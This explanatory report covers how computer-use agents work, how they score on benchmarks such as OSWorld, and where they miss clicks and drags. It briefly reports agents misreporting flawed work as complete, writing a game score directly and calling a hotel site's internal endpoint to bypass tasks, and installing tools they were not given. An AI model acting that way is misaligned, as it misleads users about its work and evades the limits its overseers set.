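# How computer-use agents differ from people at a screen, and what training data explains

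## What a computer-use agent is and how its control loop works

A computer-use agent is an AI model that, together with the software around it, carries out tasks on a computer by observing the computer's state and issuing actions. It works in programs that people also use, such as browsers, spreadsheets and booking sites. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues include systems that press buttons themselves or write code that does, but exclude chatbots that only tell a person which buttons to press.

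Companies began selling such agents in late 2024, and two years later the best ones finish many office and browser tasks about as reliably as people do, but they often do the work differently. Some of that difference may come from the models' training data, and some from their tools, their rewards and how they receive the screen's contents.

### One booking, made by a person and by an agent

Suppose a traveller with a Friday ticket wants to switch to a cheaper flight on the same route. A person opens the airline's site, glances over the page, moves the mouse to the date field and picks Thursday. The cheapest fare has a nine-hour layover, so the person chooses the next cheapest and presses "Change booking". The person watches the screen the whole time, so they see when a price updates or a warning appears, and they can correct the pointer while it is still moving if it drifts off the button.

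An agent gets the same request as a sentence of text. A program called the harness, which connects the model to the computer, takes a screenshot or reads the page's structure and sends the result to the model with the request. The model replies with an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 340 from the top. The harness performs the click, captures the screen again and sends that back. This cycle, called the control loop, ends when the model replies without an action or the harness reaches its step limit. The windows, buttons and menus on the screen make up the graphical user interface (GUI), and a recorded sequence of screens and actions, by a person or an agent, is called a trace.

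Sager and colleagues write one turn of the loop as

a_t ~ π( · | o_t, i, h_t )

At step t, the model receives only an observation, o_t, of the computer's state. A screenshot, for example, shows the window in front but not the processes running behind it. The policy π (here, the model) picks the next action a_t based on the observation, the instruction i and the history h_t of earlier observations and actions. The "~" means the choice is partly random, so the same agent may take different steps to find the same flight on two attempts.

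### The loop, step by step

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the public documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the loop in detail. In that design, the developer runs a desktop, usually a virtual one, and the developer's program, not the model, captures every screenshot and performs every click.

The agent can first lose information at the screenshot, which the harness often has to shrink because models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's sample code takes a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels and scales it by about 0.88, to 1330 by 864. The model then gives coordinates for the smaller image, and the harness must divide them by 0.88 before it clicks on the real screen. A harness that skips the division will miss in a consistent direction, even if the model has read the page correctly. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use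 with Claude* ranks correct downscaling above every other optimisation. Shrinking can also make small text unreadable. Where a person would lean closer, Claude has to request a separate "zoom" action, which returns one region at full resolution.

The larger loss is what happens between screenshots. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that screenshots are usually three to five seconds apart and that the agent receives no sound. The model may never see a two-second notice that a fare has risen, or a slide that changes and changes back. It also can't follow a video or hear a spoken instruction. Keeping old screenshots does not help, because they too show only the moments after earlier actions.

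Li and Shi tested how much of this comes from the interface by changing what the models received without retraining them. Their software watched the screen between steps, transcribed speech, and had the model write a short note on whatever was visually new. One task asked how many of the five reviews in a rotating display contained the word "excellent", but a screenshot could show only one review at a time. On 100 such browser tasks, the software raised success by as much as 48 percentage points. The researchers built the tasks to be unsolvable from still images, so the figure does not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary office work. The result does show that the harness can cause failures that look like weaknesses of the model.

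Next the model reasons and chooses an action. A person changing a flight roughly remembers every page so far, but the model can draw only on the text and images still in its context. Screenshots fill that context quickly. Anthropic puts each at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models process input. Many harnesses therefore discard old screens. Sager and colleagues found that almost 60 of the 87 agents they reviewed used some form of history, and a common shortcut was to keep past actions but discard what the screen had shown. Such an agent may have a record of opening the Thursday fares but not of the prices, unless it wrote them down. Li and Shi's results are consistent with this, since most of their gain appeared only once the model had turned the extra frames into lasting text. For its newest models, Anthropic now advises developers to resize screenshots and leave the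 history intact.

The reply must specify an action from the action space, the list of actions that the harness allows. Anthropic's list has 17 entries, including clicking at a coordinate, dragging, scrolling by a number of wheel clicks, typing a string, pressing a key combination and waiting. Turning a description such as "the Change booking button" into a place on the screen is called grounding. A person does this while moving the pointer, watching the screen and adjusting until the pointer arrives, whereas the agent chooses a point before acting and learns from the next screenshot whether it was right.

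Claude often returns several actions together, such as a click on the search field, some typing and a fresh screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails. But a click that lands on the neighbouring field counts as a success, because the computer did carry it out, so the harness goes on to type into the wrong box. A person would probably notice the mistake by the second or third letter. Some applications also respond slowly, so Anthropic's example code pauses for half a second after a click to let the page update. The harness then sends the new observation back to the model, and the loop starts again.

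### Screenshots, page structure, or both

Besides screenshots, an agent can work from text that describes a web page. The DOM (Document Object Model) is the browser's tree of everything on the page. The accessibility tree, made for tools such as screen readers, is a shorter description that lists buttons, links and fields with their names. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts browsing agents by input into DOM-based, vision-based (which this report calls screenshot-based) and hybrid.

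Anthropic's *Browser use tool* combines screenshots with a text tree of the page's elements. From the airline's page, the model might receive a line such as `button "Change booking" [ref_7]`, and it can then request a click on ref_7 without giving coordinates. The browser-automation tool Playwright offers models a similar method without screenshots. References make grounding much easier because they stay valid when an advertisement loads and pushes the button down the page, whereas a pixel coordinate would then point at something else. Reading the tree also often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot.

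Some tools take the agent further from what a person does. One setting of Anthropic's page reader returns elements outside the visible part of the page, which a person would have to scroll to find. Another tool sets the value of a form field directly, so the agent can choose from a drop-down menu without opening it.

Maps and drawing surfaces often have no useful entries in the tree, so Anthropic's tool falls back on screenshots and coordinates for them. The gaps are wider on the desktop, where Sager and colleagues describe the Windows equivalent of the tree as often incomplete because programs use so many different toolkits. They argue that general-purpose agents should rely on pictures, since visual conventions vary less between sites than code does. They cite results on Mind2Web, a benchmark built from real websites, where agents reading text succeeded less than 10% of the time and agents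 using a large vision model reached 38%. These results date from 2024 or earlier, and the vision agents also ran on a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision. The case for hybrids doesn't depend on this comparison, because a model that can use both kinds of observation can take whichever the page supports.

### Clicking and commanding

How the agent acts is a separate choice. With GUI control, it clicks, scrolls and presses keys to operate visible controls. With command-line interface (CLI) control, it types commands and code. For example, it can total a column of fares by running a short script on the file, without opening the spreadsheet program.

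Code can also operate the GUI, so the two methods overlap. In its current developer guide, OpenAI describes a harness in which the model writes a script that moves the mouse and presses keys. One script can contain many actions, loops and conditions, so it could check seven departure dates and record each fare before the model receives anything back. OpenAI recommends this method for its GPT-6 Astra model and keeps single mouse and keyboard actions as an alternative. An earlier version of the guide, *Computer use*, stated that OpenAI explicitly trains GPT-5.4 and later models for such harnesses. An agent's tendency to use code rather than click may therefore reflect a decision by its developer.

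### From October 2024 to late 2026

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in October 2024, with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer Simon Willison said the new model could give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, which earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do reliably enough to direct a mouse. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* described the goal as having Claude take existing pieces of software and "simply use them as a person would". Anthropic acknowledged that Claude could not yet drag with the mouse, and that it missed short-lived notifications because it received the screen as a "flipbook" of still images. During one recorded demonstration, Claude left a coding task to browse photographs of Yellowstone National Park. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on full desktop systems, it completed 14.9% of tasks, compared with 70–75% for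 people.

Three months later, in January 2025, OpenAI released a research preview of Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which ran the same cycle of screenshot, reasoning and action and reached 38.1% on OSWorld. OpenAI trained the model to ask the user for confirmation before placing an order, sending an email or entering login details.

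By late 2026, computer use had become a standard feature of the large AI products. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it promoted the model's ability to operate the user's computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In November, Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*). The loop itself changed little over these two years, but the newer harnesses let a model send several actions per turn, read the page as text, or write code.

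### Three senses of "human-like"

When someone calls an agent human-like, they may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*The same result* means that the computer ends up in the state a competent person would have left it in. In this case, the traveller has the Thursday ticket at the lower fare. A checker can judge this from the final state alone.

*The same method* means that the agent reaches the result by steps comparable to a person's. For example, it searches by date, compares fares, rejects the long layover and changes the booking through the site's own form. Judging whether the methods match requires traces from both the agent and the person.

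*The same physical execution* means that the agent moves the pointer, presses keys and scrolls the page the way a person does. Checking this requires a log of individual mouse and keyboard events.

Wang and colleagues' study shows how physical execution can differ even when the result and method are similar. They built a website with a flight-booking form, an online shop and a discussion forum, and recorded seven commercial and open-source agents and 56 students using it. All seven agents completed all the tasks, matching the students' results. The form left little room for different methods because everyone had to fill in much the same fields, and most agents changed a similar number of fields to the students. But the students' pointers traced continuous paths between clicks, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. Several agents also pasted their text or filled the field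 programmatically.

How closely an agent's method resembles a person's also does not determine how good its results are. The Claude of October 2024 worked through the same windows and buttons as a person and usually failed. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the top models scored 98% on 52 office tasks using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, which resembles how an office worker does them. With code tools in place of the browser, they scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost. The finished documents were about equally good either way.

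Training data could influence an agent's method more than its pointer movements. Anthropic's click action takes a coordinate and has no field for a path, so the pointer would jump each time a model used that action, even if the model had been trained on a million recordings of human hand movements. But the model decides which fare to inspect and when to stop comparing, and it may have learned to do both from recorded examples of people at work.

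## How often agents finish the tasks that people finish

OSWorld is a benchmark that scores agents only on their results. Claude completed 14.9% of its tasks in October 2024. AI companies compare their agents with the benchmark's human score of about 72%.

### How OSWorld grades an attempt

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use free programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The researchers drew many of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours turning the material into tests.

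Every task has a prepared starting state, a written instruction and an automatic check. For one task, the software loads a bookkeeping spreadsheet and images of receipts onto a virtual machine and opens the spreadsheet. The agent has to add the recent transactions. When it stops, a script fetches the saved file and compares particular cells with a correct copy. In another task, the agent has to clear any cookies that Amazon has stored, and the script checks the browser's cookie records for any from amazon.com. Thirty tasks are impossible, for example because the program lacks the necessary feature, and the agent passes those only by declaring them infeasible.

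The scripts don't check the steps in between. An agent that deletes the cookies with a typed command gets the same mark as one that clicks through Chrome's settings the way most people would.

### The human score of 72.36%

The first version of *OSWorld* (2024) reports how people did on its 369 tasks. The participants were computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the programs or seen the tasks before. They completed 267 of the tasks correctly (72.36%). The median task took them 112 seconds, though many took 15 minutes or more. Under the same conditions, people completed 88% of 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

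The researchers conclude that OSWorld's tasks are harder and demand more skill, but their breakdown by category suggests that difficulty explains only some of the students' failures. The students did about equally well in every category, from 70.5% in everyday programs to 75% in operating-system tasks, and they scored 73% on workflows that span several programs. If difficulty had caused most of the failures, they should have scored lower on the workflows, as GPT-4 did. GPT-4, the best agent of the time, passed 26.5% of the tasks in professional programs and 3% of the workflows. The even spread of the students' failures better fits the explanation from the research group Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark in 2025 and assumes that ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and low motivation all contributed to the human errors.

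72.36% is roughly what newcomers score on their first try at a flawed test. Someone who used LibreOffice every day would probably score higher.

The human estimate also predates repairs to the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the maintainers fixed about 300 problems in July 2025, but it still quotes the estimate from the original study. Some of those problems had caused correct answers to be marked as failures. For instance, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, and a solver could reasonably either change the blank line between them or leave it alone. The students in the original study may have lost marks in the same way. Recent agents take the repaired test, so comparing them with the students of 2024 probably favours the agents.

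### From 12% to 90%

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official list of verified results up to August 2026. The table combines some of those results with earlier scores.

| Date | System | Success rate | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% | Text description of the screen; 15 steps |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Anthropic's own figure |
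| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | OpenAI's own figure |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | Repaired tasks; code tool |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Code tool; best of ten attempts |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | No code tool |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Code tool |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | No code tool |
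| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | No code tool |

The scores from 2024 and early 2025 come from models that their developers have since replaced several times, but they show how much agents have improved at using the screen as people do. GPT-4 reached 12.24% by reading the accessibility tree, while the best model of April 2024 that worked from screenshots alone reached 5.8%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without the tree.

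Higher step limits explain only part of the rise. The 2024 agents had to stop after 15 steps, while most recent entries could take 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested at both limits in October 2025, scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. Even its 15-step score is nearly three times the best 2024 score in the table.

The date when agents passed the human score of 72.36% depends on which results are counted. AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported 76.26% in October 2025, but that was the company's own figure. The first higher score than the human one on the verified list dates from December 2025, and that system made ten attempts at each task and picked the best, an advantage the students did not have. A single model working without a code tool passed the human score in April 2026.

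Small gaps between systems mean little, because one percentage point is fewer than four tasks and most entries come from a single run. Developers' own figures can also differ from the maintainers'. OpenAI reported 38.1% for its agent in January 2025, but the maintainers measured at most 31.3% on the repaired tasks for the version they tested that July. Scores also fall when graders check the steps as well as the outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports 75.7% for Claude Opus 5 on a test that checks subgoals along the way.

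### What the tasks require

Epoch AI's review gives reasons to think a score of 86% shows something narrower than near-mastery of a desktop computer. One of its two authors inspected every task and the other checked a random sample. Most of the percentages they published reflect how often they agreed.

Most of the tasks are short, with a median of six actions, such as clicks or key presses. In one six-action task, the agent has to fill the background layer of an image already open in GIMP with green. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and recording the results, takes 104.

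Many tasks also require little use of the graphical interface. About 15% need only a terminal, where a user types commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with a script. One task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would fill the cells by hand or look for a menu command, while an agent can write a few lines of Python.

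Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets even though its harness had given it no code tool. The table's "no code tool" entries may therefore include some work the agent did with scripts. A high OSWorld score shows that an agent can complete tasks on a computer, but not how well it handles windows and menus.

Sometimes the instruction itself is hard to interpret. One task asks the agent to "align" the first text box on three slides, which could mean moving the boxes or moving the text inside them. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was too ambiguous. The reviewer who knew slide-making conventions better found the intended meaning easier to guess. An agent trained on many presentations might have the same advantage over a student.

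The reviewers judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors. Some checks are too strict. One task, to hire a car from the 10th to the 11th of next month, passes only if the agent sets both times to noon, which isn't in the instruction. Others are too lenient. When a user with a spreadsheet at 260% zoom asks to zoom out "a little bit", shrinking it to an unreadable 10% would pass. Another 10% or so of tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes. The maintainers also keep editing the tasks, so it is hard to compare scores from different months.

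These faults can lower a score as well as raise it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these, the checker had rejected valid work, and in the rest the task was broken. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved. If even 5% of OSWorld's tasks still have faults, scores of 86% and 90% are close to the highest an agent could reach without cheating, and a few more points would be weak evidence of greater skill.

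### Office work from screenshots alone

The agents in the office study that Artificial Analysis published in December 2026 could not fall back on code, which removes the main doubt about OSWorld. The study's 52 main tasks use Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. For each task, the model receives a short brief and some files in an online folder, edits the files and saves them. It can take screenshots, click, type and scroll, but it gets no text from inside the document, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. These programs draw much of their interface as a picture, so the model also can't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code.

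A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. For example, a brief might ask for a missing total in a spreadsheet of supplies, and the checker would confirm that the right cell shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed. Most tasks allow 120 turns and two hours.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, all at their highest reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores are average credit per task, not the share of files that were perfect. Two tasks that require the model to follow a drawn line, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, account for all of the points that Opus lost, more than 90% of Astra's losses and more than 80% of Terra's and Sol's. Opus must have lost roughly half the available credit on those two tasks. On the other 50, Opus scored 100% and the other three models each scored at least 99.5%.

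Most people can easily trace a line across a page by eye, but this remained hard for models that otherwise completed an office worker's tasks almost without error. Two tasks are too few to establish a general weakness, but the other losses also suggest one. Artificial Analysis traced the lost points of seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Five models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving, so the old description of agents as understanding the page but missing the button no longer fits in this kind of software.

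The models rarely warned anyone about their mistakes. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done and mentioned no limitations. The instructions told each model to finish once it believed the work was complete, and a model that has misread a figure may well believe that. Whatever the reason, the person who receives a spreadsheet with one wrong number gets the same assurance as someone who receives a correct one.

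Running the task again often doesn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. Two attempts by the same model could therefore give the same wrong number, so a user can't rely on their agreement as proof that the number is right.

Artificial Analysis had planned to publish the tasks as a benchmark. It tried making them harder until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and enlarging the parts that had caused trouble, but none of this produced fair tasks that separated the best models by their browser skills. This supports calling office work of this length "solved", but it is weaker evidence about longer jobs or programs where the screen changes while the model is thinking.

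### Is computer use solved?

Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, argued in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (September 2026) that computer use is largely solved. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) argued that benchmarks overstate the abilities of agents, which remain unreliable, slow and expensive. Steelman Labs is developing its own model to operate interfaces at human speed, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing agents can't. Its arguments are still worth checking against the numbers.

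Its main evidence was that the best agent completed only 20.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It also cited a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Both figures were soon out of date. As of early December 2026, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% on a revised version of Agents' Last Exam. In July, Clark (2026) had predicted in *Import AI 464* that scores on OSWorld 2.0 would climb as they had on the original.

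This progress also weakens Steelman Labs' forecast that larger models and more tokens are a dead end, because Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, more than doubled the score the company had cited.

Even so, an agent that completes 44% of long tasks fails more often than it succeeds. This is easy to miss because companies tend to quote the partial score, which is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent met. The binary score counts only tasks completed in full. Claude Opus 5 had a binary score of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67% in the same run. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, points out that OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score. It isn't comparable to the students' nearly identical 72.36%, which measures something different on different tasks.

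Steelman Labs also objects that the older benchmarks offered static pages, clean text and a small set of permitted actions. The complaint about text and actions doesn't hold for OSWorld, which allows any mouse or keyboard action and whose leading models now work from screenshots. It holds even less for the office study. The complaint about static pages is stronger, because a video or game keeps changing while the model decides what to do, unlike a Word document. Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a set of simple browser challenges that test reaction time and mouse control, where people succeed more than 95% of the time. Steelman Labs reports that models lag far behind but gives no score for them. Li and Shi's experiments with short-lived content also support the complaint about static pages.

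The remaining argument is that agents mostly avoid the interface. Steelman Labs gives examples from OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by reading the site's source code, finding the internal address that accepts reservations and sending a request straight to it. In a task built around a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a score of 150 directly instead of playing. Epoch AI's review found that the original OSWorld also allows shortcuts, though less dramatic ones.

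Claude Opus 5.5 and four other models lost no points to clicks or keystrokes in ordinary office programs when they could use only the screen. When they write code instead of using the interface, the likelier reason is that code takes less work or that their training favoured it. Steelman Labs infers that models take these detours because they can't use an interface as well as people do, which may be right for the game but doesn't hold for office programs.

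## Reading the screen and hitting the target

The best models lost no points to clicking errors in the office study, but buttons and cells in a static document are among the easier targets. People also select half a word, stretch a picture to fit a column, and close a notice before it disappears. Agents have been much less reliable at these tasks, partly because of how a model produces a coordinate.

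### From an image to a coordinate

The kind of model behind most screenshot-based agents divides the image into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers. It processes these together with the words of the instruction, then writes its answer, including the coordinates, one token at a time. The model learns during training which coordinates go with which places in an image.

Models don't all use the same units. To test dragging, Bout, Langevin and Riochet (2026), in *DragOn*, took pixel positions from Claude and GPT-5.4, fractions of the image from Kimi K2.5, and positions on a grid from 0 to 1000 from the Qwen models. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the grid position (750, 500) means

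x = 750/1000 × 1920 = 1440

y = 500/1000 × 1080 = 540

A harness that treated 750 and 500 as pixels would click left of the centre instead of well to the right of it.

Faults like this can look like poor aim. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, whose software tells the model that the screen is 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever its real size. On a 2560 by 1440 screen, a model aiming for the centre would give (960, 540), and the click would land too far up and to the left.

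Even with the right units, some targets are harder to hit than others. Any point inside a large button will do, but the gap between two letters may be only a few pixels wide. Shrinking the screenshot can also blur the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. In a dense table, the cells look alike, and an empty cell contains nothing to recognise. To find cell H11, the model has to line up a column heading with a row number, and if it is off by one row, it enters the value in a wrong but plausible cell. On a drawing canvas, the target may be empty space. To move a shape to the midpoint between two others, the model has to work out the position from theirs.

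People face the same difficulties, but they can correct themselves along the way. Someone selecting a sentence sees the highlight grow as they move the mouse and lets go when it reaches the full stop. An agent that requests the drag as a single action has to choose the start and end points in advance, and it sees the highlight only after the mouse button is released.

### Single clicks

The lack of correction now matters little for single clicks on visible controls. The ScreenSpot-v2 test gives a model a screenshot and an instruction, and the model must name a point inside a box around the right element. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading specialised models score 93% to 96% on this test.

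Some of the remaining errors are clicks that miss the intended element but still do what the instruction asked. For example, a product's picture and its title may open the same page. Yuan and colleagues carried out three such models' clicks on a working code-hosting site and an online shop, then compared the results with those of clicking the intended element. About one in five clicks outside the element's box did what the instruction asked on the code site, and about one in three did in the shop. Counting these clicks as correct raised each model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

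The correction is smaller on ScreenSpot-v2. This test uses still images, so human reviewers had to judge what each click would have done. They accepted 6.4% of the clicks the test had rejected, so most of the rejected clicks were wrong. The researchers estimate that the test understates models' scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points, which is enough to change the order of two models with close scores.

### Five kinds of target

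In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that click tests miss the actions on which agents fail most. They gave GPT-5.4 nearly 200 work, website and game tasks on a virtual Windows computer and examined every failure not caused by unstable machines or tools. In the work tasks, the largest source of error was wrong coordinates. GPT-5.4 made these errors far more often in complex actions such as dragging and drawing than in simple clicks.

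The researchers then built CUActSpot, a test of 206 items with five kinds of target:

- **Standard controls:** for example, drag a video's progress bar to about 10 minutes and 15 seconds.
- **Text:** place the cursor between two words, or select a numbered passage.
- **Tables:** drag the corner of a spreadsheet cell down to copy its formula into six more rows.
- **Canvas:** move one node of a diagram to the exact midpoint between two others.
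- **Natural images:** trace the outline of a tree's reflection in a photograph of water.

Three people who had not written the items tried them, and the researchers removed every item that people could not complete. They also tried to avoid testing knowledge of particular programs. Older tests include tasks such as clicking the dodge tool in Photoshop, which a person who didn't know the icon would probably get wrong too.

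For each item, the model gives one point for a click, two for a drag, or more for a drawing. In one item, a node in a diagram is already selected, and the instruction is to drag the blue arrow on its right to the left side of node 2. An item like this needs two correct regions, one around the arrow with rank 1 and one at the left side of node 2 with rank 2. It could also have a banned region over the first node, since a drag that started there would move the node instead of the arrow. The scorer would then apply these rules:

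1. If either point falls in a banned region, the answer is wrong.
2. If the correct regions have ranks, the points must hit them in that order. A drag from the arrow to node 2 passes, and the same drag backwards fails.
3. If the correct regions have no ranks, each must contain at least one point. This rule suits text selection, where dragging from either end gives the same result.

Banned regions also stop a model from passing by scattering points across the screen. The scorer doesn't carry out the drag in a real program, so a pass shows correct aim but not a finished edit.

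The table gives the percentage of items each model got right and its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of single clicks in professional software.

| Model | Controls | Text | Tables | Canvas | Images | CUActSpot overall | ScreenSpot-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 43.8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 44.5 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 55.3 | 46.9 | 68.8 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 55.3 |
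| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 44.7 | 34.4 | 68.8 | 40.6 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 26.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 42.1 | 28.1 | 34.4 | 14.1 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 15.4 | 71.1 |

GPT-5.4 did best on tables, despite their rows of similar cells. It failed more than half of the text and image items, where the target is often a gap between letters or an edge that no program has outlined. People could complete every item, so these shortfalls are large. Small differences between models are less meaningful, because one item can change the score for one kind of target by two or three points.

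A model can be good at single clicks but poor at other actions. GUI-Owl easily beat GPT-5.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests single clicks, but got only 15.4% on CUActSpot. Zhang and colleagues also compared how well the models aimed in whole OSWorld tasks. GPT-5.4 planned each step and wrote an instruction for it, and the model being tested chose the coordinates. The success rate was 37.7% with GUI-Owl and 44.1% with GPT-5.4. Phi-Ground-Any-4B, the researchers' own small model, reached 42.4% despite its low ScreenSpot-Pro score.

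### Dragging to an exact place

Bout and colleagues found that 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks require at least one drag, so an agent can score well on that benchmark while dragging badly. Their own test, DragOn, consists entirely of drags. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 27.7% of them and GPT-5.4 on 25.7%. Both did best with sliders, at 57.2% and 45.6%. Both stayed below 10% at highlighting text, which could mean selecting only the letters "cem" in "December".

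Strict scoring explains some of the failures. To widen a picture by 30%, for example, the model has to pick an end point inside a box that measures 5% of the picture's width and height. When the researchers enlarged the box to 15% of the slide's dimensions, resizing scores rose from 20.0% to 26.4% for GPT-5.4 and from 8.8% to 16.0% for Opus 4.7, but most attempts still failed.

The test's format also makes dragging harder for the models than it is for a person. The models had to give the start and end points of each drag from one still image, and Claude ran without extended reasoning. A person resizing a picture would pull the handle until the size looked right, or type the size into a box. DragOn therefore measures how well a model aims in a single attempt, and an agent that checks and adjusts as it goes might do better.

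### What newer models have improved

OSWorld-Pro, which Zhilin Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia published in September 2026, shows how newer models handle each kind of action in longer tasks. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can reach only after completing earlier ones. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, records which subgoal each step was meant to reach, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The agent passes a task only by completing all its feasible subgoals.

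Claude Opus 5 passed 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The older Opus 4.8 passed slightly more of them, 77.7%. The drop from OSWorld doesn't measure the effect of checking the steps alone, because the tasks are also harder. They involve 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on less common versions of Linux.

The next table gives the percentage of steps of each kind that made progress towards a feasible subgoal.

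| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard | Scrolling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Minimax M3 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 |

The largest improvement is in dragging, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The researchers suggest that Anthropic deliberately trained the newer model to control the pointer. Drags and pointer moves are still the weakest of the four actions for every model in the table.

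A step can hit its target and still make no progress, as when an agent clicks accurately on the wrong menu. Minimax M3 did have trouble with aim, and in one attempt it missed the x button while trying to close a window, but the researchers found that the Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely made such mistakes. The judge also agreed less closely with the human labels on progress than on completion, scoring 74.7 and 94.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, so small differences in the table should not carry much weight.

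Some wasted steps were unrelated to aim. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 irrelevant steps. These added time and expense without causing a failure, but they would have used more than half of a 100-step limit.

By October 2026, leading models could also drag reliably in simple scenes. In *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 dragged a shape into the matching outline in all 150 trials. These drags were simpler than DragOn's, so the scores don't show how much the same models have improved at highlighting letters or resizing pictures.

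The researchers then made the result of each mouse movement harder to predict. The pointer stayed at the centre of the screen while the view moved around it, and the shape moved by an unknown multiple, g, of the distance the agent requested:

movement of the shape = g × requested movement

If g is 0.5, a request to move the shape 100 pixels moves it 50. An agent can find g by making one test movement and comparing the screenshots before and after it. People make a similar adjustment when they use a mouse with an unfamiliar speed setting. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 2% of these trials, and Claude Opus 5 in none.

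In the traces that Lu and colleagues inspected, agents sometimes pressed the mouse button without checking how far the view had shifted. In a related task, turning part of a picture until it lined up with the rest, Astra sometimes reached the correct angle and then kept turning. Telling Astra to explore first and explaining that the view moved with it helped a little, raising its successes at dragging from 1 to 11 out of 50.

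An agent can make this kind of correction from still images if it gets one after every movement. Lu and colleagues trained a much smaller model to move, check the new screenshot and move again. Its success rate rose from 41% earlier in training to 92%, while a version limited to complete clicks and drags never succeeded. The leading models therefore fail at least partly because of how they use the feedback they can get.

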